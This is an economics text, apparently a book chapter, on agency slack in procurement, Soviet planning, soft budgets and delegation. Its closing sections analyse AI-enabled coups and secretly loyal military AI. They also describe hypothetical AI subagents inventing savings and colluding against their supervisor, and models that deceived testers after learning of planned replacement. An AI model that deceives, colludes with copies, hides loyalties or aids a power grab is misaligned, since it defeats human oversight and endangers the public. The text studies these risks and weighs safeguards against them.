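An agency could sensibly put off buying furniture until it knew it could afford it, so a year-end rush does not prove waste. Liebman and Mahoney looked at the quality of major information technology projects, which the government rates partly on whether they keep to their budgets and schedules. Projects that began in the last week of the fiscal year were between 2.2 and 5.6 times as likely to have a lower rating, depending on the method. The ratings mainly measure how well a project went, so they don't show whether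 officials bought a useful system too hastily or bought one that nobody needed.

The Department of Justice could keep some unspent money for later technology purchases, and its technology spending did not jump at the end of the year. This suggests that the expiry rule caused much of the rush elsewhere, although one department is weak evidence. Stuart Baumann (2019) proposed procrastination as another explanation for such spikes. If he is right, letting agencies keep their money would help less, since officials could put off their decisions for another year.

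Legislators have a reason not to let agencies keep unspent money, as Jensen's theory of free cash flow would suggest. An agency with large savings could operate for years without asking them for money. This control has drawbacks, including the projects that agencies rush through in September, the last month of the federal budget year.

### Corruption and passive waste in Italy

A government office may overpay because the official in charge takes bribes, or because he buys badly without gaining from it. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and passive waste in government spending*, call the first *active waste*, because the decision maker benefits, and the second *passive waste*. They studied purchases of standard goods, such as paper and desks, by about 200 Italian public bodies between 2000 and 2005.

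Some government bodies paid much more than others for equivalent goods. If all had paid as little as the body at the 10th percentile, spending on these goods would have fallen by about a fifth. The working paper *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (Prat, Bandiera and Valletti, 2008) reports that the central administration paid at least 22 percent more than semi-autonomous agencies, with local governments in between.

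To separate the two kinds of waste, the researchers used Consip, a national purchasing agency that negotiated prices other public bodies could choose to use. Suppose two offices each pay $60 for a box of paper and Consip offers it at $45. The official in the first office stays with his supplier because he receives a $10 bribe from it for each box and would lose that by switching. The official in the second office pays $60 because he bargains badly or has to follow slow procedures, and he would lose nothing by switching. If corruption explained most of the differences in price, the offices that usually paid the most should have avoided Consip.

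They were in fact more likely to use it. Bandiera and colleagues estimated that passive waste made up 83 percent of the total. This is good evidence that bribery is not the main cause of high prices for ordinary office goods, though the conclusion may not hold for large construction contracts, where prices are harder to compare and there is more to steal.

Passive waste still includes some laziness by officials, however. An official who pays $60 because he cannot be bothered to telephone a second supplier is enjoying what Hicks called the quiet life. He will also welcome Consip, because it saves him the call. The test therefore cannot distinguish laziness from ignorance or red tape, which also cause passive waste.

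A later paper on Italian purchasing, *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization*, finds that public bodies in the earlier study saved 28 percent on average when they bought through Consip, and that Consip's arrival also brought sizable savings to bodies that did not use it. Those bodies may have learned from published prices what they should be paying, or used those prices to threaten their suppliers. Either would help an official who had been overpaying in good faith.

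Many offices resisted when Italy began to require joint purchasing. Castellani, Decarolis and Rovigatti examined all Italian public contracts from 2015 to 2017 and found that offices about to lose their independence made purchases earlier, split contracts into lots below the legal thresholds, and joined the smallest joint purchasing bodies they could. Officials probably wouldn't have gone to this trouble if they gained nothing from doing their own buying. They may have wanted to protect favored suppliers, but they may also have thought that a distant agency would buy the wrong things.

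Research elsewhere suggests that ability matters a great deal. Michael Best, Jonas Hjort and David Szakonyi (2023) followed Russian purchasing officials who worked with more than one organization, and found that differences among officials and among organizations explained much of the variation in prices for the same goods. Francesco Decarolis and colleagues (2020) found that more competent US federal offices had fewer delays and cost overruns on their contracts, and that cooperation within the office seemed to be an important reason. So an office can waste money because its members don't work together, even if none of them gains from the waste.

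### More authority or more pay in Punjab

Governments usually respond to high purchase prices by adding supervision, but supervisors are agents too. Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat (2021) tested alternatives to this with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, in an experiment on 600 officials who bought supplies for public offices in 26 districts. A government auditor had to approve the documents before a supplier could be paid. Auditors could demand more papers or delay approval, and some left many approvals until the end of the budget year.

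The researchers randomly divided the officials into four groups. One group received more authority, with more cash to spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents auditors could require. Another could earn bonuses of up to two months' salary for getting good value. A third group received both, and the fourth received neither.

Authority alone lowered prices by 9 percent without reducing quality, and it helped most where auditors tended to delay approvals. Bonuses had little effect overall but lowered prices where auditors approved purchases promptly.

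A simple example shows why the auditor matters. Suppose a supplier charges $100 for toner to an honest buyer who pays at once. An official whose purchases are checked in advance adds $5 through carelessness or favors to friends, and one who can buy without that check adds $12. A slow auditor makes suppliers wait months to be paid, so they charge another $20.

| Auditor | Price with advance checks | Price with a free hand |
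|---|---|---|
| Prompt | $105 | $112 |
| Slow | $125 | $112 |

The official is equally unreliable in both rows, but the checks save $7 under a prompt auditor and cost $13 under a slow one. A bonus is also more useful under a prompt auditor. Suppliers raise their prices when approvals come late, and the official cannot control the delay, so he can earn little by bargaining harder.

Unlike the supervisor in Tirole's model, the Punjab auditors could cause harm without a secret deal, because they faced no consequences for their delays. The right policy for an office therefore depends on whether the auditor or the official being audited has more slack.

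The experiment tested only officials who already had their jobs. The researchers' VoxDev article, *Autonomy*, warns that greater authority might attract dishonest people to the work, though it might also improve supervision. The article recommends combining greater authority with rigorous audits after purchase. In Hungary, by contrast, Ferenc Szucs (2024) found that officials with more freedom to choose suppliers paid higher prices and picked less productive firms. The two results are compatible if Hungary's rules had prevented favoritism with few drawbacks, while Punjab's checks had mostly caused delay.

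## Hidden reserves and soft budgets in planned economies

In a centrally planned economy, the government runs the factories and farms. Soviet planners gave each factory a production target, usually in rubles, and the director's income and career depended on reaching the target. The director knew much better than the planners what the factory could produce.

### The Soviet factory

Joseph Berliner learned how Soviet directors behaved by interviewing people who had left the country, and published the results in 1957. Missing a monthly target by 1 percent could cost a director a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of his salary. Supplies often failed to arrive, and superiors could raise the target without warning. Directors protected themselves by understating their capacity and hoarding materials, equipment and workers.

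Suppose a factory can make 120 tractors a month when its steel arrives on time and 100 when it doesn't. A director who admits this gets a target of 120 and loses his bonus whenever steel is late. If he claims that 100 is the most he can make, he earns the bonus every month.

Directors had to hide their reserves because planners who found them would have put them to use. *Forging Success* (Harrison 2010) describes several cases from Communist Party investigations. In 1952 a textile factory near Vladimir met its target with machines that were not in its plan. In 1958 a cotton farm in Uzbekistan exaggerated its yields by growing cotton on undeclared land. Such reserves made sense for each enterprise, but they left fewer supplies for the others, which then had more reason to hoard.

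A director without enough reserves could report output that did not exist. On August 31, 1943, a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had met its August target, but it did not meet it until September 15. On the last day of September, the factory was still 44 percent short of that month's target. It reported success again on October 2 and made up the shortfall by October 15. The regional party leaders knew about the shortfall and encouraged the factory to make it up quietly. The scheme probably came to light because the factory won third prize in a national contest, and its workers, who knew the prize was undeserved, began to grumble.

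Buyers often had to take part, since they would notice missing goods. In 1960, farms in the Ovruch district of Ukraine sold the state 2,000 tons of potatoes for 680,000 rubles and promised to deliver them in the spring. By then the potatoes were gone, so the farms paid 1.4 million rubles, the retail price, to buy them back on paper. The farms had met their target, and the state buyer could show a purchase and a sale at the planned profit. But the farms lost 720,000 rubles, and the cities of eastern Ukraine never received the potatoes.

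These arrangements resemble the secret bargains between supervisors and workers in Tirole's model. But nobody had to bribe the supervisor here, because a regional party secretary also looked successful when his factories and farms met their targets.

### What the interviews and archives can show

The émigrés said that small lies were common but large ones were rare because they were dangerous. However, the Soviet government let only junior staff emigrate, and many of them knew of such frauds only secondhand.

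Harrison examined 59 trials from 1946 and 1947 and 88 party investigations from 1943 to 1962 that had confirmed fraud. Where he could measure the hidden shortfall, it averaged nearly a quarter of the target. The files contain only frauds that someone discovered, and officials probably selected the more serious ones, so this average does not refute the émigrés. Harrison infers that minor fraud must have been far more common, but no one can tell from the files how common it was.

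The cases are better evidence of how superiors responded to fraud. The party settled four out of five cases with a transfer or a milder penalty, and the penalties had no measurable relation to the size of the fraud. Short campaigns interrupted this tolerance. In one that began in 1946, courts convicted 242 of the first 249 people prosecuted and sentenced four to death.

Similar bargaining went on at the top of the government. Gregory and Harrison (2005), in *Allocation under Dictatorship*, report that ministries proposed modest targets to Gosplan, the state planning agency, while setting harder ones for their own factories. The ministries also withheld information, citing national security. Sergo Ordzhonikidze led the fight against disloyal managers as head of a party control body, but defended them once he became minister of heavy industry.

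Stalin complained about such "selfishness" among his ministers. He relied on Gosplan to tell him the truth, and could do so because he did not hold it responsible for production. He could have any of these people shot, but his government still did not act as one agent.

### The ratchet effect

A director who exceeds his target shows the planners that he can, and they may demand more the next year. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modeled the resulting choice between a bonus now and harder targets later. Suppose each unit above the target earns a bonus *b*, and planners adjust the target by a fraction *λ* of the difference between output and target:

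next target = this target + *λ* × (output − this target).

If *b* is 100 rubles and *λ* is 0.5, one extra unit this year earns the director 100 rubles. It also raises next year's target by half a unit, which costs him 50 rubles. If his output returns to normal, half of that increase remains the year after and costs him 25 rubles, then 12.5, and so on. These losses eventually add up to the whole 100 rubles, so he gains only because the bonus comes first. With *r* for his discount rate, the losses are worth

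*bλ*/(1 + *r*) + *bλ*(1 − *λ*)/(1 + *r*)² + … = *bλ*/(*r* + *λ*)

today. Subtracting this from *b* gives

real reward for a one-time unit = *b* × *r*/(*r* + *λ*).

If the director values a ruble next year at 0.9 rubles today, *r* is 0.111 and his real reward is about 18 rubles, or 18 percent of the advertised bonus. A permanent improvement loses the same share of its value. An extra unit every year would be worth 1,000 rubles to him today with a fixed target, but 182 with a target that rises by this rule.

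A director who expects to leave soon cares less about future targets. If he has an even chance of moving to another post each year, and his successor inherits the target, his real reward rises to 71 percent of the bonus. Moving directors around therefore weakens the ratchet, but it also gives them less reason to maintain their machines.

Harrison found 16 false reports that gave the claimed output as a percentage of the target. No claim was below 100 percent, and the median was 100.9 percent. The directors could have lied about much higher output and received a larger bonus. They may have held back because they feared harder targets, but larger lies would also have been easier to detect.

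### Planners who cannot ignore what they learn

The planners in Weitzman's model follow a known rule. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, argue that real planners seldom bind themselves to one. Soviet planners did not even commit to the current year's targets. According to Gregory and Harrison, the plans in the ministries' files were all labeled "draft" or "preliminary", and searches found only one final annual plan, for light industry in 1939. In 1946 the aviation minister complained that it "is better to have one plan than to change it twenty times".

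In Freixas and colleagues' model, a factory is either strong or weak, and only its director knows which. The planners set a pay scheme for the first year, then set another for the second after seeing the first year's output. Once they know that a factory is strong, they demand so much in the second year that it earns nothing beyond its costs. A strong factory can avoid this by producing only as much as a weak one in the first year, but it then gets a smaller bonus.

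Suppose each strong factory gains the equivalent of 30 rubles from easier terms in the second year if all strong factories hide their strength by producing little. If instead only weak factories produced little, the planners would take low output as proof of weakness and offer even easier terms, so a strong factory that hid its strength would gain the equivalent of 50 rubles.

| First-year bonus that a strong factory loses by hiding | What strong factories do | What planners learn |
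|---|---|---|
| 30 rubles or less | All hide | Nothing |
| Between 30 and 50 rubles | Some hide | Which factories are strong, in some cases |
| 50 rubles or more | All produce what they can | Which factories are strong |

The planners can usually make hiding capacity more expensive for a factory's director by raising the first-year bonus, so they have to pay for the information or do without it. A promise to keep the same terms for both years would remove the reason to hide if the director believed it, but he does not, because the planners would gain by breaking it once the factory has shown what it can produce. Planners would therefore learn more if they could commit themselves not to use what they learn when setting the second year's terms.

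If there are only two kinds of factory, a large enough bonus can reveal which kind each one is. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) models ability as a continuous range, and in that model no first-year scheme leads every agent to reveal his ability.

### The ratchet in experiments and private firms

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011), by Gary Charness, Peter Kuhn and Marie Claire Villeval, reports a laboratory test of the theory. Able workers often held back when a firm could use their output to set harder terms later. This almost stopped when firms competed for workers or workers competed for jobs. Workers who can move to another firm do not depend on their employer's promises, and workers who can be replaced risk their jobs by pretending to be less able. In an earlier experiment with Chinese students and factory managers, David Cooper and colleagues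 (1999) found that participants learned only gradually to hide high productivity, so a new bonus may work better at first than later.

The sociologist Donald Roy, who worked in an American machine shop in the 1940s, saw pieceworkers hold their earnings to about $1.25 an hour on jobs where they could have earned more, because they expected management to cut the rate. Laffont and Tirole (1988) quote two psychologists who thought such fears had some basis. Jan Bouwens and Peter Kroos (2011) found that store managers at a Dutch retailer who had done well in the first three quarters of the year let sales slip in the fourth, when further success would mainly have raised their next target.

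*The Ratchet Effect*, a study of senior managers based on surveys from 2011 to 2019, explains that the usual tests can also find a ratchet where there is none. A manager who has become better at the job may get a higher target that is no harder to reach, so he has not been penalized for his success. The study therefore looks at whether good performance makes later targets seem more difficult.

Employers could also base each manager's target on the results of comparable units, so that his own effort would not raise his target. This works only if the managers do not agree to hold back together.

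### The soft budget constraint

Governments in planned economies also had trouble refusing money to enterprises that ran at a loss. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this the soft budget constraint. The state might cover a loss with a subsidy, a tax reduction, a loan that nobody expected to collect, or permission to raise prices. A director who counted on such help had little reason to economize and asked for as many inputs as he could get. Kornai thought this demand explained why planned economies were always short of goods.

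The Soviet government tried to make enterprises live within their budgets, but Gregory and Harrison report that it soon gave up. Enterprises that ran out of money left their suppliers unpaid, and the state bank eventually covered the debts. Help was not automatic, however, or directors would not have bothered to lobby for money and take legal risks to raise their prices.

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1992) proposed that officials and producers created shortages on purpose so they could collect bribes from customers. On that theory, producers should have wanted low official prices. The archives contain many cases of producers pushing prices up, which is good evidence against the theory, at least for the Stalin period.

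Kornai attributed the state's generosity to its paternal attitude toward enterprises. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin (1995) showed that even a state that cares only about money may keep paying. Suppose a bad project costs 100 million rubles and yields nothing after a year, but would yield 120 million if the state spent another 100 million. Even then, the project would lose 80 million overall, so the state should never start it. After a year, however, the first 100 million is gone either way, and spending the second would gain the state 20 million.

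The director knows from the beginning that the project is bad, but he enjoys running it as long as the state lets him finish. He would not propose it if he believed the state's threat to refuse more money. He doesn't believe the threat because he can work out, as the state can, that the state will do better to keep paying once the project has started.

Dewatripont and Maskin argue that dividing the lending among several lenders can make the threat to cut off funding believable. Suppose the first lender can provide only the first 100 million, and the project needs another 100 million to finish. It will then yield 120 million if the first lender supervises it closely, and 90 million if not. A second lender would take most of the proceeds, leaving the first little reason to supervise. The second lender foresees this and refuses to pay 100 million for a return of 90 million. Directors then stop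 proposing bad projects, but the same arrangement can prevent good projects that take a long time to pay off.

Soviet weapons research fits this account. The authorities paid for it in installments and kept funding projects that they would not have started had they known the full cost. They never closed a research establishment for losing money, but they sometimes cut funds without warning or demoted managers. The party may have been lenient toward fraud for a similar reason. It had already invested in training and promoting its managers, and Harrison notes that hasty punishment would have wasted that investment.

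### Hungary and China after reform

Hungary abolished compulsory production targets for most enterprises in 1968 and told them to pursue profit. Kornai and Ágnes Matits later found that taxes and subsidies had evened out profits so much that an enterprise's original profit had little effect on the amount it kept. Ending the targets removed one reason to hide capacity, but budgets stayed soft.

China's state enterprises gained more freedom in the 1980s, including the right to keep part of their profits. Theodore Groves and colleagues (1994) studied several hundred of them and found that those with more autonomy paid more bonuses, and that productivity rose with stronger incentives. The government did not grant autonomy at random, so some enterprises may have received it because they were already promising. Even so, the results suggest that slack can fall without a change of owner.

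From the late 1990s the Chinese government closed or sold many small state firms and kept the large ones. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song (2015) found that by 2007 the surviving state firms had nearly caught up with private firms in output per worker, but still produced much less per unit of capital. One would expect this if managers faced pressure over staffing but could still borrow cheaply.

Lenders had reason to expect rescues until some state firms defaulted. In November 2020 Yongcheng Coal, a company owned by Henan province with the highest domestic credit rating, missed a payment on a 1 billion yuan bond, which shocked investors who had assumed the province would pay. But Zhe Geng and Jun Pan (2024) found that as private firms' defaults rose after 2018, investors put a higher value on government support, and the gap between the borrowing costs of private and state firms widened. Occasional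 defaults had therefore not convinced investors that state firms' budgets were hard.

### Competition, information and commitment

Planners had poor information partly because they could not commit to leaving targets alone. Directors knew what their factories could produce but hid it because the planners would have used the information to raise their targets. Better information at the time of a rescue would not have hardened budgets, since the state in Dewatripont and Maskin's model already knows that a project is bad when it funds it a second time. But directors would have hoarded some supplies even if they had trusted every promise, because a factory with a fixed target still needed spare steel when deliveries failed.

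The effect of competition is harder to isolate. A rival can take over a failing factory's work only if the state lets the factory shrink or close, so competition removes little slack where budgets are soft. But the laboratory results suggest that competition can partly substitute for a promise by giving people somewhere else to go. China changed incentives and competition at about the same time, so we cannot tell from its record how much each contributed. Still, the large state firms' low output per unit of capital, after years of competing with private firms, suggests that competition is not enough to remove slack while lenders expect the state to pay.

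## When slack is useful

Soviet directors hoarded steel partly because deliveries were unreliable, and owners can want spare resources for the same reason. Owners can also gain by leaving managers free to make decisions that the owners would not have made. These two claims need different evidence, because a company can have spare resources without giving its managers this freedom, or the reverse.

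### Spare resources

Richard Cyert and James March described the firm as a coalition of groups with conflicting goals. They defined organizational slack as whatever the firm gives these groups beyond the minimum needed to keep them in it. Slack builds up in good years because the groups' demands rise more slowly than the firm's income, and the firm can cut it in bad years without losing anyone it needs.

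A useful reserve can look like waste when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the pump company pays $300,000 a year for a spare machine crew. Each year there is a 20 percent chance of a breakdown that would cost $2 million in lost orders without the crew. The crew saves $400,000 a year on average, so the owners should keep it, even though an auditor would find it with nothing to do in four years out of five.

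Slack also prevents quarrels. A production manager wants to make six months' supply of one pump model before switching to the next, because changing tools is expensive, while the sales manager wants every model in stock. With a large warehouse, both can get what they want, and nobody has to decide whether cheap production matters more than fast delivery. The company avoids the influence costs of an argument. But its departments still have different goals, and the argument will start when the company can no longer afford the warehouse.

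Cyert and March also expected slack to pay for experiments that no department could justify on a tight budget. In *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?*, Nohria and Gulati (1997) describe the critics' reply that slack weakens the incentive to innovate and pays for wasteful research. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, proposed that both sides are right, because more slack means more experiments but less discipline over them. Innovation should therefore peak at an intermediate level of slack.

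They found this pattern in 264 departments of two multinational companies. To measure slack, they asked managers how much output would suffer if the department lost a tenth of its working time or budget. Managers may not know the answer, or may not want to admit that their department could manage with less.

Other studies disagree about the pattern. *Organizational slack*, which covers 529 Taiwanese high-tech companies from 1997 to 2005, reports that in some circumstances companies performed better with a lot of slack or very little than with a moderate amount. *Swinging a double edged sword* (2010) argues that slack can both help and hinder growth. The idea that it helps comes from the economist Edith Penrose, who thought managers were eager to find uses for idle resources. Jensen feared the same eagerness in oil executives. Whether this eagerness helps the owners depends on what the new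 projects earn.

Francis Daniel, Franz Lohrke and colleagues (2004) pooled dozens of studies and found that firms with more slack tended to have better financial results. But success also creates slack, since a firm with a popular product has cash left over whether or not spare cash helped it invent the product. Slack can also look more harmful than it is, because a department that is losing customers has idle staff.

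Goldfarb, Agrawal and colleagues (2019), in *Slack Time and Innovation*, avoided much of this problem by studying university breaks, whose dates do not depend on anyone's success. During breaks, people near the universities posted more projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and the increase was largest among the best and the worst projects. Free time apparently let people work harder on good ideas and pursue ideas they would otherwise have dropped. This is better causal evidence than comparisons between firms, although people raising money for their own projects may behave differently from a company's employees.

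### Why an owner might keep her distance

A manager may search harder for good projects if he expects the owner to let him choose among them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. An owner with formal authority can overrule any proposal. But when she knows too little to judge one, the manager has real authority, because she usually does best to approve his proposal rather than pick a project herself that might be worse.

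Suppose a manager searches for investment projects and proposes the one he likes best, which earns the owner $2 million. If the owner investigates, she finds another that would earn her $8 million and orders him to carry it out instead. He gains nothing from that project, so he searches less when she is more likely to intervene.

| Share of proposals the owner investigates | Chance that the manager finds projects | Average profit when he does | Expected profit |
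|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| One-third | 50% | $4 million | $2 million |
| Two-thirds | 25% | $6 million | $1.5 million |
| All | 0% | – | 0 |

If *x* is the share she investigates, her expected profit in millions of dollars is

0.75(1 − *x*)(2 + 6*x*),

which is largest when *x* is one-third. (This leaves out the cost of investigating.) If the manager's favorite project earned her $4 million or more instead of $2 million, she would do best never to investigate.

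A promise to investigate only a third of the proposals would be hard to believe. Once the manager has made a proposal, the owner gains $6 million by investigating it, so she will want to investigate every time. A manager who foresees this does not search at all. Soviet planners faced a similar problem, because they could not promise to ignore what they learned about a factory's capacity.

Aghion and Tirole describe several ways to make such restraint believable. The owner can give the manager formal authority over some decisions, or she can take on so many subordinates that she has no time to check them all. In their model, the best organizations leave superiors somewhat overloaded. So if a European company in Hoang and colleagues' survey let its divisions spend some capital without approval, it was not necessarily neglecting those divisions.

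The model also predicts that owners will delegate decisions that matter a lot to the manager and little to them, and decisions on which the two sides mostly agree. Aghion and Tirole think this fits what companies do. Divisions often control manufacturing, purchasing and short-term investment, while headquarters keeps long-term investment, advertising and bargaining with unions, which affect the rest of the company. Delegation can also bring out information. A subordinate whose interests differ widely from his superior's may hide what he knows so that his superior cannot overrule him. If he has formal authority over the decision, he no longer has that reason to hide it.

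*Large shareholders, monitoring, and the value of the firm* (Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi 1997) applies this reasoning to ownership. A shareholder with 1 percent of the stock gains too little from an investigation to cover its cost, so scattered ownership commits shareholders to leaving managers alone. Suppose a shareholder with 20 percent would investigate a third of the proposals, and one with 60 percent would investigate them all. In the example, shareholders as a group then do better if the largest owns 20 percent rather than 60. The separation of ownership from control that worried Berle and Means can therefore benefit shareholders, up to a point.

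Shareholders might instead supervise the manager closely and pay him a bonus for each project, which Burkart and Panunzi (2006) allow for in *Agency conflicts, ownership concentration, and legal shareholder protection*. Suppose a search costs the manager the equivalent of $1 million and succeeds half the time. He will search only if success is worth at least $2 million to him. Shareholders can pay him a $2 million bonus or let him take perquisites that he values at $2 million. The bonus is cheaper if perquisites are worth less to him than they cost shareholders, as is often the case.

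The argument for keeping a distance is therefore strongest where bonuses cannot be tied to the quality of a project. Aghion and Tirole's basic model goes further and assumes that the manager does not respond to money at all.

There is some evidence that delegation improves performance. Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2021) found that in the industries hit hardest by the 2008 financial crisis, firms that had given their plant managers more power before the crisis did better than centralized firms. Local managers may have searched harder for solutions, or they may have known more about local conditions. Delegation also helped in the purchasing experiment in Punjab, but mainly because it freed officials from slow auditors.

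### Officials and soldiers who refuse

A manager's freedom can help an owner achieve legitimate aims, but it can also protect other people from a principal with bad aims. Aghion and Tirole argue that contracts or laws should protect employees from orders they find offensive, such as orders to cover up a scandal or pollute a river. In their model, the employees benefit from this protection and are then more willing to take the job. The people who live by the river gain as well.

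On October 20, 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was demanding Nixon's recordings of White House conversations about the Watergate scandal. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would protect Cox's independence, and he resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The third in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening. The refusals helped cause a public outcry, and Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, who eventually obtained the recordings. Nixon resigned the following August.

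Richardson disobeyed the president but kept his promise to the Senate. Senior officials often have more than one principal, so an act that counts as slack to one can be obedience to another.

Refusal can also stop an order outright. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They planned an assault on the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, but officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit were unwilling to carry it out. The coup collapsed on its third day. The officers do not deserve all the credit, because the thousands of civilians who had gathered around the building probably influenced them.

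Officials can use the same freedom to block legitimate orders. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Many Southern officials responded with delays, legal obstacles and school closures. Ten years later, only about 1 percent of Black children in the South attended school with white children. These officials claimed to serve another principal, the voters of their states, many of whom opposed the ruling.

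Whether such freedom does more good than harm depends on how harmful the abuses would be. Suppose a government issues 1,000 orders. Ten are abuses that would each do $100 million of harm, and each of the others is worth $1 million. If officials block half of the abuses and 5 percent of the legitimate orders, they prevent $500 million of harm at a cost of about $50 million. If each abuse would do only $5 million of harm, they prevent $25 million of harm at the same cost, and the public would be better off with officials who always obeyed. The case for disobedience is therefore strongest for rare and disastrous orders, such as an order to help overthrow a government.

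### Obedient AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, that AI could remove this check. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and has to keep them loyal. AI systems that outperform the best human experts could replace these people, and developers could make the systems loyal to a single person. A leader would not need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

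A government staffed this way would have almost no agency slack. It would act as one agent more completely than any human organization, so if its leader had bad aims, nobody inside it would stand in the way.

Davidson and his coauthors do not expect AI systems to be this loyal by default, since the public and other parts of government would want them to follow the law. But a head of state who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to ask that military AI obey him. In one of their scenarios, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and the robots carry out some illegal orders. Developers could also build systems that appear to serve the army but are secretly loyal to someone else, such as the head of an AI company. This would be an extreme agency problem, because the army would not know its agents' real principal.

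Developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders. This might constrain leaders better than human officials do, since Nixon needed only one person willing to dismiss Cox, whereas every copy of an AI system might refuse. Forethought recommends such training but notes that the law is often unclear, especially in a constitutional crisis. A leader could use AI to draft a legal argument that persuades military AI systems to obey, and an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the others. Systems that refuse too readily could obstruct an elected government, as the Southern officials obstructed the Supreme Court. People may also be reluctant to let machines decide which orders are lawful.

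Another reply is that the danger is speculative. It depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when the report appeared in April 2025, and on armies and ministries giving that AI work that people now do. The events of 1973 and 1991 show that human refusal can matter, but not that governments will replace the people who could refuse.

Davidson and his coauthors propose safeguards that would preserve some human discretion. No one person would command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several human officers, each in charge of a small group of machines, or would need several people's approval. A court might also be able to veto them. Armies would buy AI from several independent developers and keep a remote off switch that did not depend on the AI's own judgment. AI systems would alert independent bodies if anyone asked them for help with a coup.

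Independent auditors would need good access to look for secret loyalties. In an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) that Forethought cites, teams that could examine a model's training data found its hidden objective, but a team that could only ask the model questions did not.

A leader who wants power could try to abolish these safeguards. Davidson and his coauthors answer that the leader could not single-handedly remove some of them, such as the terms of a contract with an AI company, and that many leaders would attempt a coup only if they saw an easy opportunity. This answer is plausible but untested. Requiring several approvals also slows lawful orders, so governments will be most tempted to drop the requirement in wartime, when Davidson and his coauthors expect new military systems to get the least scrutiny.

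## Slack among AI agents: arguments, experiments and one incident

In its warning, Forethought assumes that AI systems would carry out a leader's wishes with almost no slack. Researchers can now test part of this assumption, because companies already use groups of AI agents to write software and do research. Often one agent divides a task among several subagents and combines their results. The subagents may all be instances (running copies) of one model, each with its own task and its own context (the text available to it).

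Suppose a supervising agent at the pump company asks three instances of a model to each cut costs in one division without harming the product. *Conflicting payoffs* could spoil the result if each instance earns a score only for its own division's savings, because an instance that finds a cheaper supplier then has no reason to tell the others. *Lost information* could spoil it if the supervisor forgets to pass on the condition about the product, so an instance that would have respected it buys cheaper seals. The instances could also have a *shared wrong goal*. If training has taught the model to produce savings that look good in a report, all three may invent savings and help each other make the figures agree.

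Conflicting payoffs and lost information divide an organization. The supervisor could remove the conflict by scoring all three instances on total savings, and restore the information by repeating the condition. Neither step would help if the model had learned the wrong goal, because the instances would share that goal and could act together against their principal.

### Why copies might have little slack

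Carl Shulman argued in 2010 that software copies of human minds could form superorganisms, groups whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the coordination problems of human groups, whose members' goals always differ somewhat. The economist Robin Hanson likewise expected copies of one person to trust each other more than strangers do.

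Instances of a current AI model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. An instance can therefore expect another to behave much as it would in the same position. A company can also supervise AI agents in ways that no employer can supervise people. It can give a thousand copies the same chance to cheat and count how many do. It can record everything an instance writes, return it to an earlier state, or replace it with a copy of a better one.

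In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described how a fully automated company might use these abilities. It could copy its best workers along with everything they know, and a central model could take in far more of what the copies were doing than any human chief executive can. This would reduce both conflict and the loss of information.

Bostrom's argument depends on the copies having a common goal, but identical programs can have different goals. Two copies of a selfish man would each want the same $100 for himself. Similarly, two instances that both try to maximize "my score" have the same instructions but different goals, because "my score" means a different score for each.

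### Why separate instances might have more

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) that economists' principal-agent theory applies to AI agents whenever subagents know things their supervisor does not and have different goals from the supervisor.

They give three reasons why a supervising agent will know less than its subagents. First, each instance can hold only a limited amount of text in its context, so what one instance has read is unknown to the others unless it shares it. Second, the supervisor cannot tell from a subagent's weights how it will behave. Third, a subagent's reasoning usually stays hidden, and the explanation it gives afterward may leave things out. The reasoning may become even harder to read if future models reason in numbers instead of words.

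A supervisor that runs on the same model as its subagents has an advantage, because it could predict what a subagent would do by considering what it would do in the same position. But it would need to read everything the subagent has read. If ten subagents each read a million words, the supervisor would have to read ten million to check them fully, so dividing the work would save little.

The evidence that subagents' goals will differ is weaker. Rauba and colleagues cite tests in which models behaved deceptively, for example after learning in a simulated setting that someone planned to replace them. These tests show that a model can depart from its principal's aims, but not that instances of one model will work against each other. A model that wanted to avoid replacement might cooperate with its copies to do so.

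### Agents smarter than their principals

In 2019, Hanson used economics to answer the worry that people will gradually lose control to the AI systems they delegate work to. In economists' models, an agent with private information earns some extra income, called an agency rent. Hanson argued that these rents are limited and that the models don't imply they grow as agents become more intelligent. The rents are limited partly because a principal who expects to lose by delegating can refuse to delegate.

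Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020 that the models rarely cover agents who are smarter than their principals. In most of them, the principal does not see what the agent does but knows everything he could do. A board cannot forbid a fraud in a contract, or allow for it when deciding whether to hire someone, if it has never thought of that fraud. The models also usually assume that someone will enforce the contract, which may be impossible against a very powerful AI system. A limit derived from ordinary contracts may therefore not apply to such systems, although this reply does not show that losses would be large.

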